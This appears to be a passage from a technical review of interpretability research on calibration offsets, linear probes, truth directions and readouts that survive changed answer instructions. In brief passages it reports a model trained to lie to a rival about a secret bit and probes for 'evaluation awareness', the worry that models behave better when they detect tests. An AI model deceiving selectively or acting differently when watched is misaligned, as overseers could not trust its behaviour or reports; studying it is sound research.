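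Contextual calibration raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on the logic task only to 55.9 percent. Its estimates of the offset varied by two standard deviations depending on the placeholder, and Villuri and colleagues conclude that the offset depends on real content. Zhou, Wan and colleagues had seen a similar failure in *Batch Calibration* (2023) and suggest a reason. When a task asks whether one text supports another, a placeholder in both positions is not neutral, because "N/A" seems to follow from "N/A". They instead average each label's log probability over a batch of real, unlabelled items and subtract that average. With two labels, this sets the mean margin to zero, which is close to using the median as the threshold.

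### Offsets across prompts and models

If prompts affect accuracy mainly by moving the threshold, the size of the offset should predict accuracy while the ranking stays fairly stable. Villuri and colleagues tested this on 120 combinations of five models, three phrasings, four pairs of answer labels and two orders of the options. In the 90 combinations whose labels had a natural meaning, accuracy and the size of the offset had a rank correlation of −0.93. When the offset exceeded about two standard deviations, accuracy was near chance even in models with good rankings.

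Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a large enough offset makes every answer the same. The stronger evidence is that AUROC varied two to eight times less than accuracy across each model's prompts. For the 4-billion-parameter model, correcting the offset reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts from 10.7 to 2.2 percentage points.

The larger Qwen3 models had little need for a correction under the standard prompt.

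| Measure on the logic task | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free-form answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced choice | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of a probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8-billion-parameter model scores low on free-form answers mainly because some of its responses contain no YES or NO. Comparing the YES and NO logits avoids this problem, with or without a fitted threshold. Even in the larger models, the probe recovered some correct verdicts that the answers missed. On the 82 trials that the 4-billion-parameter model got wrong, the probe gave the right verdict 63.4 percent of the time.

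Villuri and colleagues describe the offset as a property of small models that disappears in larger ones. The 0.6-billion-parameter model already had an offset of +2.6 standard deviations before it was trained as an assistant, whereas the 4-billion-parameter model's was −0.2. But they tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters, and results from other tasks are evidence against this as a general rule.

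Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, measured thresholds in 44 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Their questions asked whether using a tool was wise in a given situation. Each situation has a state v on a scale where 0 is normal, and each tool changes the state by a fixed amount t. The evidence in favour of the tool is how much closer it brings the state to 0:

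evidence = |v| − |v + t|

A humidifier with t = 2 brings a very dry room from −2 to 0, so the evidence is +2 and the right answer is Yes. In a dangerously wet room at +3, it moves the state to +5, so the evidence is −2 and the right answer is No. Dong and colleagues then fitted a curve to each model's answers:

probability of Yes = σ(a × (evidence − τ))

Here *a* measures how well the model distinguishes good uses from bad ones, and τ is the evidence at which the curve crosses 50 percent. An unbiased model would have τ = 0.

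Of the 21 models with well-determined thresholds, 18 had a positive τ, meaning they answered Yes too rarely. Size did not determine the threshold, since two releases of the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small had values of +2.18 and −1.10. In nine of the 21 models, the rate of Yes answers never reached 50 percent, so the sign of τ is more reliable than its exact value.

A preference for the word "No" would produce the same pattern as reluctance to use the tool. To separate the two, Dong and colleagues also asked whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that answering "No" favoured using it. The preference for "No" explained most of the bias in four of 16 models, but the other 12 remained reluctant after accounting for it. Adding a fixed direction to a model's activations moved its threshold without significantly changing its ability to tell good uses from bad ones. Villuri and colleagues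 had not tried to move the threshold inside the model.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested ten leading commercial models on 20 moral dilemmas and found that preferences for an answer word or a printed position were widespread but differed from model to model. On questions of logic and probability, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found some models strongly biased towards Yes and others towards No.

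A single sentence in the prompt can move the threshold. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open models whether German texts came from a human or an AI, and told them that either 20 or 80 percent were from an AI. An ideal judge would raise the odds of "AI" by a factor of 16 between the two prompts, from 1:4 to 4:1, which adds ln 16 = 2.77 to every margin. Models without assistant training shifted by 6 to 51 percent of this amount. After assistant training, five of the six shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal amount. The ranking of the texts changed much less, and in no consistent direction.

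### When moving the threshold cannot help

Changing the threshold cannot fix a reversed ranking. The 4-billion-parameter model's ranking was reversed when letters replaced YES and NO (AUROC 0.03), and correcting the offset left its accuracy at about 50 percent. The three categories of Villuri and colleagues do not cover this case, because the margin is highly informative but has the wrong sign.

Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, show that many calibration methods can only shift the margin. Theirs can also rescale it:

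corrected margin = w × margin + b

With w = 1, this is an ordinary shift. A negative w reverses the ranking and would turn an AUROC of 0.03 into 0.97. On a five-way sentiment task with eight examples, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 44 percent accuracy with this method and 25 percent with the alternatives. Gundem and colleagues attribute the gain to a negative w. The sign of w can't be determined from the median margin, so they find it with labelled examples held back from those already in the prompt.

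Laubrock argues that such reversals limit Villuri and colleagues' account, and also found them with ordinary answer words. Models judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Before assistant training, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B answered "False" almost every time, although a probe separated true from false statements perfectly in both. This resembles the failure in Qwen3-0.6B, but the margins differ. Laubrock's sensitivity scores correspond to an AUROC of about 0.71 for OLMo 2 and 0.27 for Apertus. Correcting the offset would therefore help OLMo 2 somewhat, but would make Apertus perform worse than chance.

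The reversal may occur because the models fail to account for the word "not". When Laubrock trained a probe on plain statements and applied it to the negated ones, the probe ranked false statements above true ones in both models. It apparently tracked whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the negation. The margins may have depended on the same association, although Laubrock did not test this statement by statement. Further training on example dialogues raised both models' AUROC to at least 0.99.

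### What the probe and the margin respond to

A high AUROC on the logic task does not prove that the model checked each conclusion against its premises, because some foils sound implausible by themselves. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the prompt, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.962 to 0.817, and it was 0.828 when they substituted premises from another argument. Much of the signal therefore came from the conclusion alone.

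The share depended on the type of foil. For negated conclusions, the probe reached 0.933 without any premises. For foils that swapped the roles of two entities while keeping the same words, it reached only 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so the model had clearly compared those conclusions with the premises. The same doubt applies to the margin, because a model that treats negated sentences as less plausible could give them lower margins without following the argument.

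Villuri and colleagues designed the ant task to remove such clues. The model judges a proposed end position on a grid, and every wrong position is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, so the position alone gives no information about the answer. A probe given only the position had an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

For Qwen3-0.6B, neither the margin nor the probe was very informative on paths of four to six moves. On paths of two or three moves, the probe reached 0.704 but the margin only 0.587, so moving the threshold would recover little of what the hidden states contained. A model with 1.7 billion parameters had a margin AUROC of 0.799 on the ant task, and a fitted threshold raised its accuracy from 52.5 to 70.9 percent. Most of the verdict therefore reaches the logits on the logic task, but not on every task.

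Probes are harder to interpret when a model writes its own conclusion. Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions and used two other language models to grade them. Ten visible features of the text, including its length, format and completeness, predicted correctness better than a probe on the hidden states did. For the 4-billion-parameter model under strict grading, the AUROC was 0.947 for the visible features and 0.818 for the probe. The models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which can be detected from the text alone.

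Poor labels made the probes look better than they were. When a conclusion counted as correct if it contained the right keywords, the probe's AUROC was 0.856, close to the 0.870 for the visible features. Keyword labels partly reflect the surface of the text, so a probe can predict them without detecting whether the reasoning is right. Even before the model began to write, four simple measures of the problem's difficulty, such as the number of premises, predicted success better than any probe.

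## Can one readout work whatever answer is requested?

Readouts fitted separately to each instruction show that the hidden states contain a verdict, but each readout may use a different direction. In a stricter test, Jang and colleagues fitted one direction under the ordinary Yes/No instruction and applied it unchanged to other instructions. It ranked items almost as well when the model had to answer with letters, digits or a sentence, but much worse when the question was negative or "No" meant correct. Removing about eight directions from the readout recovered most of the loss.

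### Building the readout

Four models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) answered questions from GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), MMLU, ARC-Challenge and TriviaQA (general knowledge), and then judged their own answers. The two Qwen models got too few ARC-Challenge questions wrong for a reliable test, which left 14 combinations of model and dataset. The models also judged whether one text follows from another (ANLI) and whether a reply is safe (BeaverTails). Jang and colleagues used the final-layer hidden state at the last prompt token, just before the model answers.

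1. *Fit the readout.* Under Yes/No, subtract the average state of items with incorrect answers from the average state of items with correct answers. The result is the direction w.
2. *Compare instructions.* For each item, subtract its state under one instruction from its state under another. The pairs come from five answer formats (Yes/No, True/False, A/B, A/B with the meanings swapped, and a full sentence) and from positive and negated questions about entailment and safety.
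3. *Centre the differences.* Subtract the mean from each set of differences, which removes any shift that is the same for every item.
4. *Find the main directions.* Singular value decomposition finds the direction along which the differences vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the rest, and so on. The leading directions form the columns of a matrix E and span the *expression subspace*.
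5. *Choose how many to keep.* Repeat the calculation on two halves of the training items and keep as many directions as the halves agree on. The median was eight, out of several thousand dimensions.
6. *Remove them from the readout.* Compute

w′ = (I − EEᵀ)w

I is the identity matrix, and EEᵀw is the part of w that lies inside the subspace. Jang and colleagues call the score from w′ the "isolated judgment"; the matching term in this report is *isolated readout*. Only the first step needs labels that mark which answers are correct.

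The estimate of E for the correctness task excluded four instructions: the negated question and the three in which "No", "False" or "0" means correct.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a hidden state has only two components. The first is 1 if the model's verdict is "correct" and −1 if it is "incorrect". The second is 1 if the model is about to output "Yes" and −1 if it is about to output "No".

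| Instruction | Item | State | Score with w = (1, 2) | Score with w′ = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes means correct | Correct | (1, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| Yes means correct | Incorrect | (−1, −1) | −3 | −1 |
| No means correct | Correct | (1, −1) | −1 | 1 |
| No means correct | Incorrect | (−1, 1) | 1 | −1 |

The readout w = (1, 2) ranks the items correctly under the ordinary instruction and backwards under the reversed one. Between the two instructions, the correct item's state differs by (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2) and the incorrect item's by (−1, −1) − (−1, 1) = (0, −2). Both differences lie on the second axis, so E is the single direction (0, 1). Removing this direction from w leaves (1, 0), which ranks the items correctly under both instructions.

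Testing under the ordinary instruction can't reveal the problem, because the verdict and the word always agree there, so any readout with positive weights would separate the two items. In this example, the exact difference between the class means is proportional to (1, 1), which would score both items 0 under the reversed instruction.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls such complete agreement between two possible labels *perfect aliasing*. In his experiment, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model learned to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe fitted only on ally trials, where the truth and the required answer coincide, had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 on the same hidden states. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and the prompt stated the bit outright, so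 the result shows that the hidden states still contained the bit but not how much of the gain came from separating the two labels.

### Why a new threshold cannot restore the ranking

Moving the threshold doesn't change the order of the scores, so it could not correct the reversed letters in the logic task. It can't help in the two-dimensional example either, because the incorrect item scores 1 and the correct item scores −1 under the reversed instruction.

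In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) describe an apparent exception. They trained small networks to stop reporting a feature, then restored one constant in the output, which raised the AUROC for detecting the feature from 0.505 to 0.815. These networks replace every negative score with zero, which had left many different scores tied. Restoring the constant brought back the scores' original order, which adding a constant cannot change.

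Models may also favour one answer word. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found a bias towards "no", whether "no" expressed agreement or disagreement. A bias of equal strength on every item would only shift the threshold, so it couldn't explain a fall in AUROC. Reversing the sign of the score would not correct the average falls that Jang and colleagues measured, since it would turn an AUROC of 0.650 into 0.350 and one of 0.504 into 0.496.

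### Changed symbols and changed meanings

The table compares the frozen Yes/No readout with the isolated readout and with a readout fitted on labelled states from the instruction being tested. For entailment and safety, the negation pairs used to estimate E came from the correctness task.

| Judgment | Instruction | Frozen | Isolated | Fitted to this instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Yes/No | 0.815 | 0.818 | 0.815 |
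| Correctness | Negated question | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| Correctness | No means correct | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.805 |
| Correctness | False means correct | 0.665 | 0.787 | 0.803 |
| Correctness | 0 means correct | 0.787 | 0.809 | 0.810 |
| Entailment | Negated question | 0.504 | 0.827 | 0.827 |
| Entailment | No means entailed | 0.661 | 0.858 | 0.846 |
| Safety | Negated question | 0.480 | 0.891 | 0.881 |
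| Safety | No means safe | 0.522 | 0.885 | 0.894 |

Changing only the symbols barely lowered the frozen readout's score. On the correctness task, it scored 0.798 when the model had to answer A or B and 0.807 when it had to write a sentence, both within 0.006 of readouts fitted to those formats. Swapping the meanings of A and B also had little effect (0.792, compared with 0.801 for a fitted readout), perhaps because neither letter ordinarily means "correct". The score fell much more when "No" or "False" had to express a positive judgment, or when the question was negative.

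Some individual results are much worse than the averages. On TriviaQA, negating the question barely changed the AUROC of Qwen2.5-14B's own logit margin (0.855 to 0.853), but the frozen readout fell from 0.859 to 0.174. The isolated readout scored 0.829. Qwen2.5-7B showed the opposite pattern on MMLU, where its margin fell from 0.757 to 0.351 while the frozen readout fell only from 0.779 to 0.733.

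The two-dimensional example suggests why. A model that follows the negation outputs "No" for a correct answer, which reverses the component for the output word and makes the readout err. A model that overlooks the negation still outputs "Yes", so its answer is wrong but the readout keeps working. Across the 14 combinations, the drop in the readout's performance under negation had a rank correlation of 0.62 with how often the model output the right word. A falling probe score may therefore mean that the model is following the instruction well.

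Jang and colleagues then wrote down their predictions before testing six more models. In Gemma-2-9B, isolation raised the AUROC under negation from 0.545 to 0.798. In the other five, which had 7 to 32 billion parameters, the isolated readout came within 0.02 of a readout fitted to the instruction. The frozen readout fell to 0.42 under negation in the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, but lost at most 0.03 in OLMo-2-7B, so it needed little correction there.

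The repair was less complete in two other tests. When the models judged options written for MMLU and ARC-Challenge instead of their own answers, isolation raised the AUROC under negation from 0.518 to 0.827, compared with 0.854 for a fitted readout. When the wordings used to estimate E differed from those in the test, the median AUROC under negation was 0.763 or 0.788, depending on which wordings were held out. With matching wordings, it was 0.802 or 0.811.

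### Where in the network the readout fails

Fitting and applying the readout at different depths shows that the instructions begin to interfere only in the later layers. The table gives AUROCs for the correctness task, with w and E re-estimated at each depth.

| Depth | Yes/No, frozen | No means correct, frozen | Negated, frozen | No means correct, isolated | Negated, isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
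| One quarter | 0.699 | 0.700 | 0.699 | 0.701 | 0.702 |
| One half | 0.786 | 0.781 | 0.783 | 0.782 | 0.784 |
| Three quarters | 0.818 | 0.756 | 0.756 | 0.808 | 0.818 |
| Nine tenths | 0.813 | 0.648 | 0.632 | 0.799 | 0.811 |
| Final layer | 0.815 | 0.640 | 0.650 | 0.781 | 0.802 |

This agrees with the multiple-choice experiments, in which probes could identify the winning option before they could identify its letter. When the prompt gave the response format before the question, a linear classifier could identify the format instruction with an AUROC of 0.99 before the model produced any answer, so the model doesn't simply encode the required format late.

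In the table, the frozen readout halfway through the network scores 0.781 when "No" means correct, the same as the isolated readout at the final layer. A developer could therefore match that score by choosing an earlier layer, without estimating a subspace. Isolation at three quarters of the depth scores about 0.03 higher.

A readout that works across instructions may still fail when the prompt contains no instruction to judge correctness. Jang and colleagues fitted a readout at the last token of the proposed answer, before the question about correctness, and it scored 0.741. The same direction scored 0.730 at the end of the prompt, while a new direction fitted there scored 0.818. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found a similar difference in models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. For simple facts, the probe directions for a bare statement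 and the same statement after "Is the following correct?" were almost perpendicular in many layers. Directions fitted under different evaluation instructions were closely aligned.

To test whether the readout direction affects the answer, Jang and colleagues added w to the hidden state three quarters of the way through the model's layers. Adding one standard deviation of w raised the logit of the response meaning "correct", relative to its alternative, by 2.39 under Yes/No, 1.30 under A/B and 0.46 when the letters' meanings were swapped. Random directions had almost no effect. But these tests used w rather than w′, so they don't show that the model uses the part of the readout left after isolation. In one of Jayabahu's steering tests, the direction that gave the better truth readout influenced the answers less.

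### Fine-tuning the probe can cost it transfer

A logistic probe can fit its training data more closely than a difference of averages can. A setting called C controls how closely it fits. A small C penalises large weights and brings the probe close to the class-mean direction, while a large C lets it use finer details. Jang and colleagues fitted such probes with the Yes/No format and measured their AUROC on other formats.

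| C | Yes/No | A/B | A/B with meanings swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 0.0001 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 0.001 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

Between C = 0.0001 and C = 0.001, the Yes/No score hardly changes but the score with swapped letters drops by 0.06, so a developer who checked only the original format would not notice the drop.

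The class mean loses its advantage when the meaning changes. Under negation, a probe with C chosen for best performance on Yes/No scored 0.732, compared with 0.650 for the class mean. The probe also beat the class mean when "No" or "False" meant correct, though it stayed well below the isolated readout.

Evidence from other tasks is similarly mixed. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) fitted probes on textbook-style medical text. The class-mean probe beat the logistic probe by an average of 0.07 on abbreviated clinical notes, the style furthest from the training text, and the two differed little elsewhere. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), logistic probes had training accuracies of at least 0.98 at every value of the regularization parameter C, but the features with the largest weights changed with C. Many directions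 fit the same training examples, which alone don't determine which direction will transfer.

### Removing the average difference is not enough

Researchers have removed unwanted information from hidden states by projection. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced INLP, which trains a classifier to detect an attribute such as gender, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats the process with a new classifier. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection along the difference between class means could do about as well as 35 such rounds. *LEACE* (2023) proved that linear classifiers are unable to detect an attribute if and only if every class has the same mean, and derived the smallest edit that makes the means equal.

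Jang and colleagues tried to make a readout independent of the instruction by erasing information about which instruction the model received, but this did not help. The median AUROC under negation was 0.694 before erasure, 0.695 after LEACE and 0.689 after INLP, compared with 0.805 for the isolated readout.

The two-dimensional example shows why LEACE has so little effect. The average state is (0, 0) under both instructions, so there is nothing to erase. The instruction does change which items have a positive second component. The method of Jang and colleagues targets this kind of change by centring the differences, which discards the average shift and keeps what varies between items.

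Other simple projections failed too. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the readout unchanged. Removing the leading directions of overall variation in the hidden states made it worse, since those directions contained almost 99 percent of w's squared length. When "No" meant correct, removing the strongest direction from the negation pairs raised the median AUROC only from 0.690 to 0.719, while removing three directions raised it to 0.770. Jayabahu similarly found that removing the direction that separates the two answer tokens in the output matrix did not repair an inverted probe.

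Speaker recognition uses almost the same procedure. Hosseini-Kivanani (2026), in *Simple Language Normalization Wins*, compared recordings of the same person speaking different languages, found the directions in which they differed most, and removed those directions to match voices across languages. Removing 30 of 256 directions lowered the equal error rate (the error rate when false matches and false rejections are equally common) from 2.70 to 2.18 percent. Removing 50 made it slightly worse, apparently because the later directions also carried information about the speaker.

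The expression subspace may also contain part of the verdict. If the verdict direction has cosine ρ with a direction that the projection removes, a fraction 1 − ρ² of its squared length remains, which is about half when ρ = 0.7. In the experiments, about half of w's squared length lay inside the subspace. Removing that part did not harm the ranking under Yes/No, where the AUROC was 0.815 before isolation and 0.818 after, but it might on other tasks. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) describes a slanted projection that removes one attribute and exactly preserves the covariance with another. Using it would require labels for the preserved attribute, so E would no longer be label-free.

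### What if the instruction changes the verdict?

The method assumes that the verdict on an item stays the same when the instruction changes. Suppose that, in the two-dimensional example, the model's verdict on an item changes from "correct" under the ordinary instruction to "incorrect" under the reversed one. The model outputs "Yes" both times, so its state changes from (1, 1) to (−1, 1). The difference, (2, 0), lies on the verdict axis. If the verdict changed like this on many items, in both directions, E would also include that axis, and the projection would remove the verdict along with the word.

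Singular value decomposition doesn't distinguish differences in verdict from differences in expression. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) applied it to differences between true and false versions of the same statement and obtained an axis for truth. The same calculation produces an expression subspace only if the verdict stays fixed.

Jang and colleagues checked this by re-estimating E from pairs in which the model's two stated answers expressed the same verdict, such as "Yes" to "correct?" and "No" to "incorrect?". Depending on the model, this kept 44 to 74 percent of the negation pairs. The median AUROC under negation was 0.784, compared with 0.805 when they used all pairs and 0.694 without isolation. When they removed the part of each difference that was predictable from the stated answers, the median was 0.782.

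The repair therefore doesn't depend on items where the stated verdict changed. This check is imperfect because it uses the stated answer to decide whether the internal verdict stayed the same. A verdict can weaken without changing the output, and a changed verdict attached to the wrong word can look unchanged. But isolation did not damage the readout under Yes/No, as it should have if E had captured most of the verdict.

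### Items with conflicting answers

Fitting a readout to correctness labels doesn't guarantee that it tracks correctness. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) tested readouts on wrong answers that a model endorsed and right answers that it rejected. In all eight comparisons, a class-mean direction fitted to correctness in one subject and applied to another tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones.

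Jang and colleagues therefore also fitted w to the model's own Yes/No answers, without using the correct answers. They then asked the negated question and tested whether the readout could still predict the model's answer to the original question. The median AUROC was 0.354 for the ordinary readout and 0.925 for the isolated one.

They repeated the test on items where the two stated answers conflicted, such as "Yes" to both "correct?" and "incorrect?". The isolated readout predicted the original answer with a median AUROC of 0.953 (range 0.760 to 0.995) across 12 model-dataset combinations. They conclude that the original verdict remained readable even though the stated verdict had changed.

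The 0.953 is weaker evidence than it seems, because on these items the model outputs the same word to both questions, so a readout that detected only the upcoming word would also predict the original answer. The result on all items is more informative because it includes items where the words differ. Qwen2.5-14B gave consistent verdicts, and so opposite words, on 78.5 percent of TriviaQA items. A readout that detected only the upcoming word would do badly there. The ordinary readout scored 0.085, but the isolated readout scored 0.933.

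Llama-3.1-8B's result on ARC-Challenge is less reassuring because the isolated readout scored 0.967 on the items with conflicting answers but only 0.762 on all items. One possible explanation is that the readout still partly tracked the output word.

### How much the label-free subspace saves

Negation pairs alone produced nearly all of the improvement on the negated correctness question. A subspace estimated only from the entailment and safety negation pairs raised the AUROC from 0.650 to 0.801, while one estimated only from the five answer formats raised it to 0.733. The pairs used to estimate E therefore included negated questions, though none about correctness. The method's success when "No" or "False" meant correct is stronger evidence that it generalises, because no pair used to estimate E had reversed the meaning of either word.

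A simpler supervised method did about as well. Jang and colleagues pooled labelled states from the A/B format and from the same format with the letters' meanings swapped, then took the difference between the class means. Since each letter stood for "correct" half the time, a preference for one letter mostly cancels out.

| Instruction | Pooled supervised readout | Isolated readout |
|---|---|---|
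| Negated question | 0.794 | 0.802 |
| No means correct | 0.789 | 0.781 |
| False means correct | 0.771 | 0.787 |
| 0 means correct | 0.804 | 0.809 |

Jang and colleagues claim that the subspace has the advantage of needing no labels from a second answer format. This may save little work in practice, because anyone with enough labelled items to fit w can run the same items under another instruction and reuse their labels. The subspace is more useful when the labelled items are no longer available, or when the labels come from the model's own Yes/No answers.

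All these tests used judgments with two possible outcomes, and answers of one word or a short sentence. They did not include ratings. When three models had to give ratings, the direction that Feldhus and colleagues had taken from Yes/No answers failed to steer them as intended. The largest model tested here had 32 billion parameters, and no model here wrote out its reasoning before answering.

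## When does a probe read the format and not the verdict?

Jang and colleagues gave the models the same items under several instructions, which let them discover that their readout partly followed the output word. Many probe experiments lack such a comparison. If all the examples of one class share a layout that the other class lacks, a probe can score perfectly by detecting the layout.

### A probe for "evaluation awareness"

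A model that can tell a test from ordinary use might behave better during the test. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*, and they often look for it by training a probe to separate benchmark questions from messages that users sent to a chatbot. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, points out that these two groups also differ in layout. To vary context and layout separately, the study used four sets of prompts:

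| | Benchmark layout | Free-form text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | Opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark |
| Deployment | User messages rewritten as benchmark questions | User messages from shared ChatGPT conversations |

A language model rewrote the prompts, for example by turning a request into a question with four options. The usual method is to train a probe only on the benchmark questions and the original user messages. Devbunova trained one probe this way on Llama-3.1-8B and another on all four sets. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe labelled as evaluation.

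| Training data | Benchmark questions | Dialogue openings | User messages | Rewritten user messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual two sets | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four sets | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

A simple model of the probe explains the errors in the first row:

score = a × context + b × layout

Suppose a probe computes the score a × context + b × layout and classifies positive scores as evaluation and negative scores as deployment. Context is +1 for evaluation and −1 for deployment, and layout is +1 for a benchmark layout and −1 for free-form text. In the usual training data the two values are always equal, so any weights with a positive sum separate the classes perfectly. A deployment user message rewritten in a benchmark layout scores b − a, so the probe classifies it as evaluation if b is larger than a. The same probe classifies an evaluation that opens as free-form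 dialogue as deployment, because its score is a − b.

Neither tone nor length explains the probe's labels. When Devbunova had user messages rewritten in formal academic language without a benchmark layout, the probe labelled almost none of them as evaluation. The two training sets had matching lengths, so the probe could not have used length to tell them apart.

Training on all four sets corrected most of the errors, but the test used new prompts from the same four sets. The second probe could therefore have learned to recognise MuTual dialogues instead of evaluations in general. It also labelled none of the prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, as evaluation. Either the model does not represent those prompts as tests, or the probe detects something narrower than evaluation.

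### A probe for types of reasoning

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, examined the claim that models represent deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning differently. They took 250 questions for each type of reasoning, using a different benchmark for each: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction, and αNLI, which asks which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of observations, for abduction. At layer 32 of 40 in Qwen3-14B, a probe identified the type of reasoning with 100 percent accuracy. A probe for the source benchmark necessarily scored 100 percent too, because the two sets of labels are identical.

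Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to predict each hidden state from the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. After they subtracted these predictions, a new probe scored about 33.5 percent, against 33.3 percent for guessing. They conclude that format explains the whole separation.

That conclusion is too strong. Each benchmark supplied only one type of reasoning, so the source variable carries the same information as the label. Subtracting what it predicts makes the class averages nearly equal, and *LEACE* proved that linear classifiers cannot separate classes with equal averages. Accuracy would have dropped to chance even if the model represented the three types of reasoning perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that this step may remove genuine signal. They suggest regressing out only the number of options and the response length, but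 leave that test to future work.

The original score of 100 percent is still not evidence that the model represents types of reasoning separately, because the probe could equally have reached it by identifying the source benchmark. A rule that uses only the number of options, calling every two-option question abductive and guessing between the other two types, is right 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 of the time. (Sahoo and colleagues report only 33.3 percent for a classifier given the number of options.) The probe remained nearly perfect when they kept only the two benchmarks with four options, so other differences, such as vocabulary, are also enough to tell the benchmarks apart.

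They also tried steering the model from one type of reasoning towards another. This corrected 40.0 percent of the wrong answers tested, compared with an average of 31.7 percent for random directions of the same size. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.286), but with at most 15 questions the test could have detected only a large effect.

### Why truth probes fail on the word "not"

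Just as a probe can track layout, a probe meant to separate true from false statements can track grammar instead of truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt a published truth detector for LLaMA-30B. They trained small neural networks on hidden states from statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies, then tested them on scientific facts and on negated versions of those facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." The table gives accuracy in percent at three of the model's last layers.

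| Test statements | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 82.6 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| Negated facts | 40.8 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Negated facts, with wider training | 52.6 | 56.8 | 60.1 |

The wider training included the original versions of the facts and 550 negated statements about companies. Even so, the probes did little better than chance.

Levinstein and Herrmann list properties a probe might detect instead of truth, including "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "true and easy to verify online". On simple, well-known facts, all three coincide with truth. The first doesn't quite fit their results. A probe for it would call every negated statement false and score about 50 percent, since about half of them are true. Scores near 40 percent suggest that the probes partly reversed the answer, as if they detected whether the earth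 and its orbit belong together and ignored the "not". Laubrock found a similar reversal with statements about cities.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the reversal with two directions. They approximate the hidden state at the end of a statement as

hidden state ≈ topic average + τ × t_G + τ × p × t_P

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The *general truth direction* t_G points from false to true in both affirmative and negated statements. The *polarity-sensitive direction* t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and the opposite way in negated ones.

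For affirmative statements, the part that depends on truth is τ × (t_G + t_P), so a class-mean probe fitted to them points along t_G + t_P. For negated statements, the corresponding part is τ × (t_G − t_P). Applying the probe to it gives

τ × (t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = τ × (|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

If the direction t_G is longer than the direction t_P, the probe also works on negated statements. If they are equally long, the probe can't rank negated statements by truth, and if t_P is longer, it ranks false ones above true ones.

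Bürger and colleagues estimated the directions at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, using six topics and leaving one out for testing each time. The general direction classified both affirmative and negated statements well. The polarity-sensitive direction classified affirmative statements well but had near-zero accuracy on negated ones. Adding statements joined by "and" or "or" did not reveal a third direction of similar importance.

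They then built a classifier around t_G and compared it with logistic regression trained on the same mix of affirmative and negated statements. On new topics in familiar sentence forms, the two were almost equal, at 93.9 and 94.5 percent. On statements with "and" or "or", which were absent from the training data, the new classifier scored 75.1 percent and logistic regression 70.2 percent.

A probe trained on one topic can also be misleading, because it may rely on something other than the truth directions that correlates with truth within that topic. When Bürger and colleagues removed both truth directions from the hidden states for statements about cities, a new probe could still separate the true statements from the false ones.

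### Early layers reverse the negated statements

How a probe handles negation can depend on the layer it is fitted at. Poulis and colleagues fitted a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, using affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated statements, however, the probes between layers 4 and 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones. Probes in the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

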